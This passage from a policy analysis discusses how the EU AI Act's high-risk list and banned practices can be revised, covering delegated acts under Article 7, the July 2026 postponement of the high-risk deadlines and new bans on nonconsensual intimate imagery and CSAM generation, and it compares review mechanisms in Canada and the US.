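### The Commission's power to edit the list

Article 7 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission add or modify uses in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, by delegated act. The use must fall within one of the list's eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. To judge the risk, the Commission must weigh many criteria, including how autonomously the system acts, how much documented harm it has caused, how much people depend on the outcome and how easily someone can reverse that outcome. The criteria also include whether a person can override the system, so the Commission can take human review into account when it edits the list.

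The Commission could probably use this power to add private health insurers' claims software, which its draft guidelines leave outside the insurance entry, without new legislation. The software arguably falls within the area of essential services, and wrongly refusing an operation can do at least as much harm as mispricing a premium. The Commission couldn't add a chatbot that acts as a companion to lonely teenagers, because none of the eight areas covers companionship. The legislature would have to create a new area.

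Removing a use from the list is much harder than adding one. The use must no longer pose any significant risk, and removing it must not reduce the overall level of protection in EU law. Suppose the Commission wanted to remove small increases in credit card limits. It might easily show that an automated decision about 50 euros poses no significant risk. It would also have to show that borrowers would be no worse protected overall, presumably because other laws on consumer credit and data protection are sufficient.

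The European Parliament and the Council can each block the Commission from adding to the list or removing from it. The European Union restated in July 2026 that a delegated act takes effect only if neither objects within three months, and that either can extend this period by three months. The Commission's power to edit the list lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke the power at any time.

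Article 112 requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the list of high-risk uses and the Act's separate list of banned practices need to change, and to report its findings. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also consider whether to add whole areas or extend existing ones.

Neither procedure seems to have changed the list so far. The Commission does not appear to have adopted any delegated act under Article 7, and the amending law of July 2026 did not change Annex III. This doesn't show that the procedure is broken, because the duties for listed uses do not apply yet and the Commission has no record of how companies comply or what goes wrong. A yearly review has the same weakness here as Canada's six-monthly one had, since reviews happen more often than new evidence becomes available.

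The list of banned practices did change, but through ordinary legislation, because the Commission can't amend it alone. The July law bans AI that generates realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. It cites the spread of "nudification" apps as the reason. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

The new rules are unusual for a law built around intended purpose. A provider breaks them if it sells a system meant to make such images, or if it fails to take reasonable precautions when the system's capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result. The legislature combined a use-based category with a capability-based one, at least for a harm that was easy to describe. It could act quickly partly because it was already considering a bill to amend the Act.

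### New dates for the same list

The main purpose of that bill, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was to change when the high-risk rules begin. These are the dates in the Official Journal:

| | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old rules for listed uses would have taken effect. The legislature cited the late technical standards and delays in setting up the national authorities meant to enforce the Act.

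The Commission had proposed that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the dates above. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. They were probably right, because a company can plan for 2 December 2027 but not for an announcement that might come in any month. But the rules will begin on that day even if the standards are late again, unless the legislature passes another postponement.

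A delay this close to the deadline also rewards companies that did not prepare. A vendor that spent the spring of 2026 testing and documenting its hiring tool paid for work that the law did not yet require, while a competitor that ignored the deadline saved the money. In 2027, more vendors may decide to wait. The European Union seems aware of this risk, since it tells the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time "to avoid further delays".

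A rule on older systems makes the new dates matter even more. If a company lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin, the duties apply to that system only once its design changes significantly. The July law clarifies that one unit is enough to qualify. A vendor that sells a single copy of a ranking tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design in 2028 and later without meeting the duties, but an identical tool first sold in January 2028 must meet all of them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

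This protects companies that built products under the earlier rules, and most laws do something similar. But it can also discourage vendors from fixing old AI tools. Suppose the vendor discovers that its tool marks down people who took time off to care for a relative. Fixing the fault properly might count as a significant change, which would bring in every duty at once. A regulator could reduce the problem by saying clearly that such corrections don't count.

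### What should start a revision

Fixed review dates are useful because they make a government look at its category even when nobody powerful is complaining about it. Canada's experience suggests setting the interval by how long it takes to gather evidence and approve a change, not by how fast the technology moves. Fixed dates are therefore a poor choice for frontier models. Between April and December 2026, models went from beating the UK institute's weakly defended test network to beating its hardened one, and regulators who reviewed a category every two years could have missed the whole change.

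Test results work better as a trigger for models like these, because a developer can run the same test on each new version. Nobody has an equivalent test for how much a benefits office relies on its software, so rules about uses would have to depend on something like reported incidents. The number of incidents and their rate can move in opposite directions. If a system makes 10,000 decisions in its first year, 1% of them wrong, and 100,000 in its second, 0.2% of them wrong, the number of wrong decisions doubles from 100 to 200 while the error rate falls by four fifths. A trigger based on the number would tighten the rules even though the system had become much more accurate, while one based on the rate would relax them even though more people were harmed.

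Many victims also never report the harm. A patient notices the wrong drug sooner or later, but a job applicant whom software wrongly ranked 60th does not know about the mistake. Incidents therefore seem a good reason to open a review, but they are a poor basis for deciding its result automatically. Article 7 takes roughly this approach. It lists documented harm as one criterion among many and does not oblige the Commission to act after any particular number of incidents.

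An expiry clause means that whoever wants to keep a rule must get it renewed. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that laws with an end date can suit newly recognised risks, because legislators have to decide again once they know more. The important choice is which provisions expire, because a deadlock lets them lapse. If the hiring entry in Annex III expired after five years, a deadlock in Brussels would end applicants' protection without a vote to remove it, whereas letting an exemption expire would restore protection.

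An expiring exemption would also help when people gradually come to depend on a tool. A provider that called its tool for summarising medical reports "preparatory" in 2028 might have to show in 2031 that officials still read the reports.

Adding examples to guidance is the quickest kind of revision, and it works well for borderline cases such as whether a loan for a holiday is an essential service. But guidance can still be late. The AI Act required the Commission to publish its examples of high-risk and other uses by 2 February 2026, and even the draft did not come out until May. Companies also can't fully rely on guidance. The Court of Justice may read the Act differently from a Commission example that a provider has followed, and the FDA's enforcement discretion reflects only the agency's current intentions. An agency can also rewrite its guidance without asking for public comment, as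 the FDA did in January.

Adaptability and certainty don't always conflict, however. Companies can plan for a category that changes every two years if they know the date, can comment on a draft and have a transition period, as Canadian departments did in 2023, but not for one that might change in any week. Colorado postponed its first law and then replaced it before it ever applied, so companies had neither a stable rule nor any experience of working under one.

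### Who can take a use off the list

In Canada, the department that wants to automate a decision also answers the questions that determine its level. The department has an interest in a low score, and can lower its score by adding safeguards if it is near a boundary between levels. It must publish the assessment, and from Level II upwards it must also consult at least one outside expert and publish the findings. But Bitar and colleagues wrote that the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under the Directive, so a department risked little by answering optimistically.

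American agencies have similar freedom. Officials can decide that a use on the presumed high-impact list is not high-impact in their case, or waive a safeguard, as long as they publish a justification. The president can also remove any use from the list by having OMB write a new memo, without the agreement of Congress or the people affected.

The EU protects the list itself much better, but there are easier ways to avoid the high-risk duties than removing a use under Article 7. A provider can decide that its own product meets one of the conditions for exemption. The Commission can also add to those conditions by delegated act if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk, which might take more systems out of the category than deleting a single use would. The July law also lets the Commission limit the AI Act's duties for regulated products where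 their own safety law protects people equally well, though these products would still be classified as high-risk. The Commission must adopt the first of these measures by 2 August 2027.

The legislature faces none of these conditions. In July it exempted machinery from most of the Act's direct duties and postponed the high-risk duties for every listed use by sixteen months. Industry had asked for relief, and some of its reasons were good. But makers of machinery and hiring software know what a rule costs them, while the people a faulty system will reject in 2027 don't yet know they will be affected. Rights groups speak for those people, with far fewer resources than industry has. This imbalance is the best argument for making a use harder to remove from the list than to add.

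Someone should still be able to remove a category and end the review it requires, but only with evidence about how often the system is wrong and how many of its errors reviewers catch. In the first section's example, review of an improved system saved 30 dollars per decision and cost 40. If a government required that review for a million decisions a year, it would waste 10 million dollars a year, and reviewers would spend time on safe cases when they could be checking dangerous ones.

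Hardly anyone collects this evidence now, although the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. The Commission must publish guidance on this monitoring, with a template for the monitoring plan, by 2 September 2027. The template could ask providers to work with their customers to recheck a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody questioned, and to record how often reviewers overrode the system and whether they were right to. Both a provider that wanted its product's use taken off the list and a rights group that wanted it kept on would then have figures to show the Commission.
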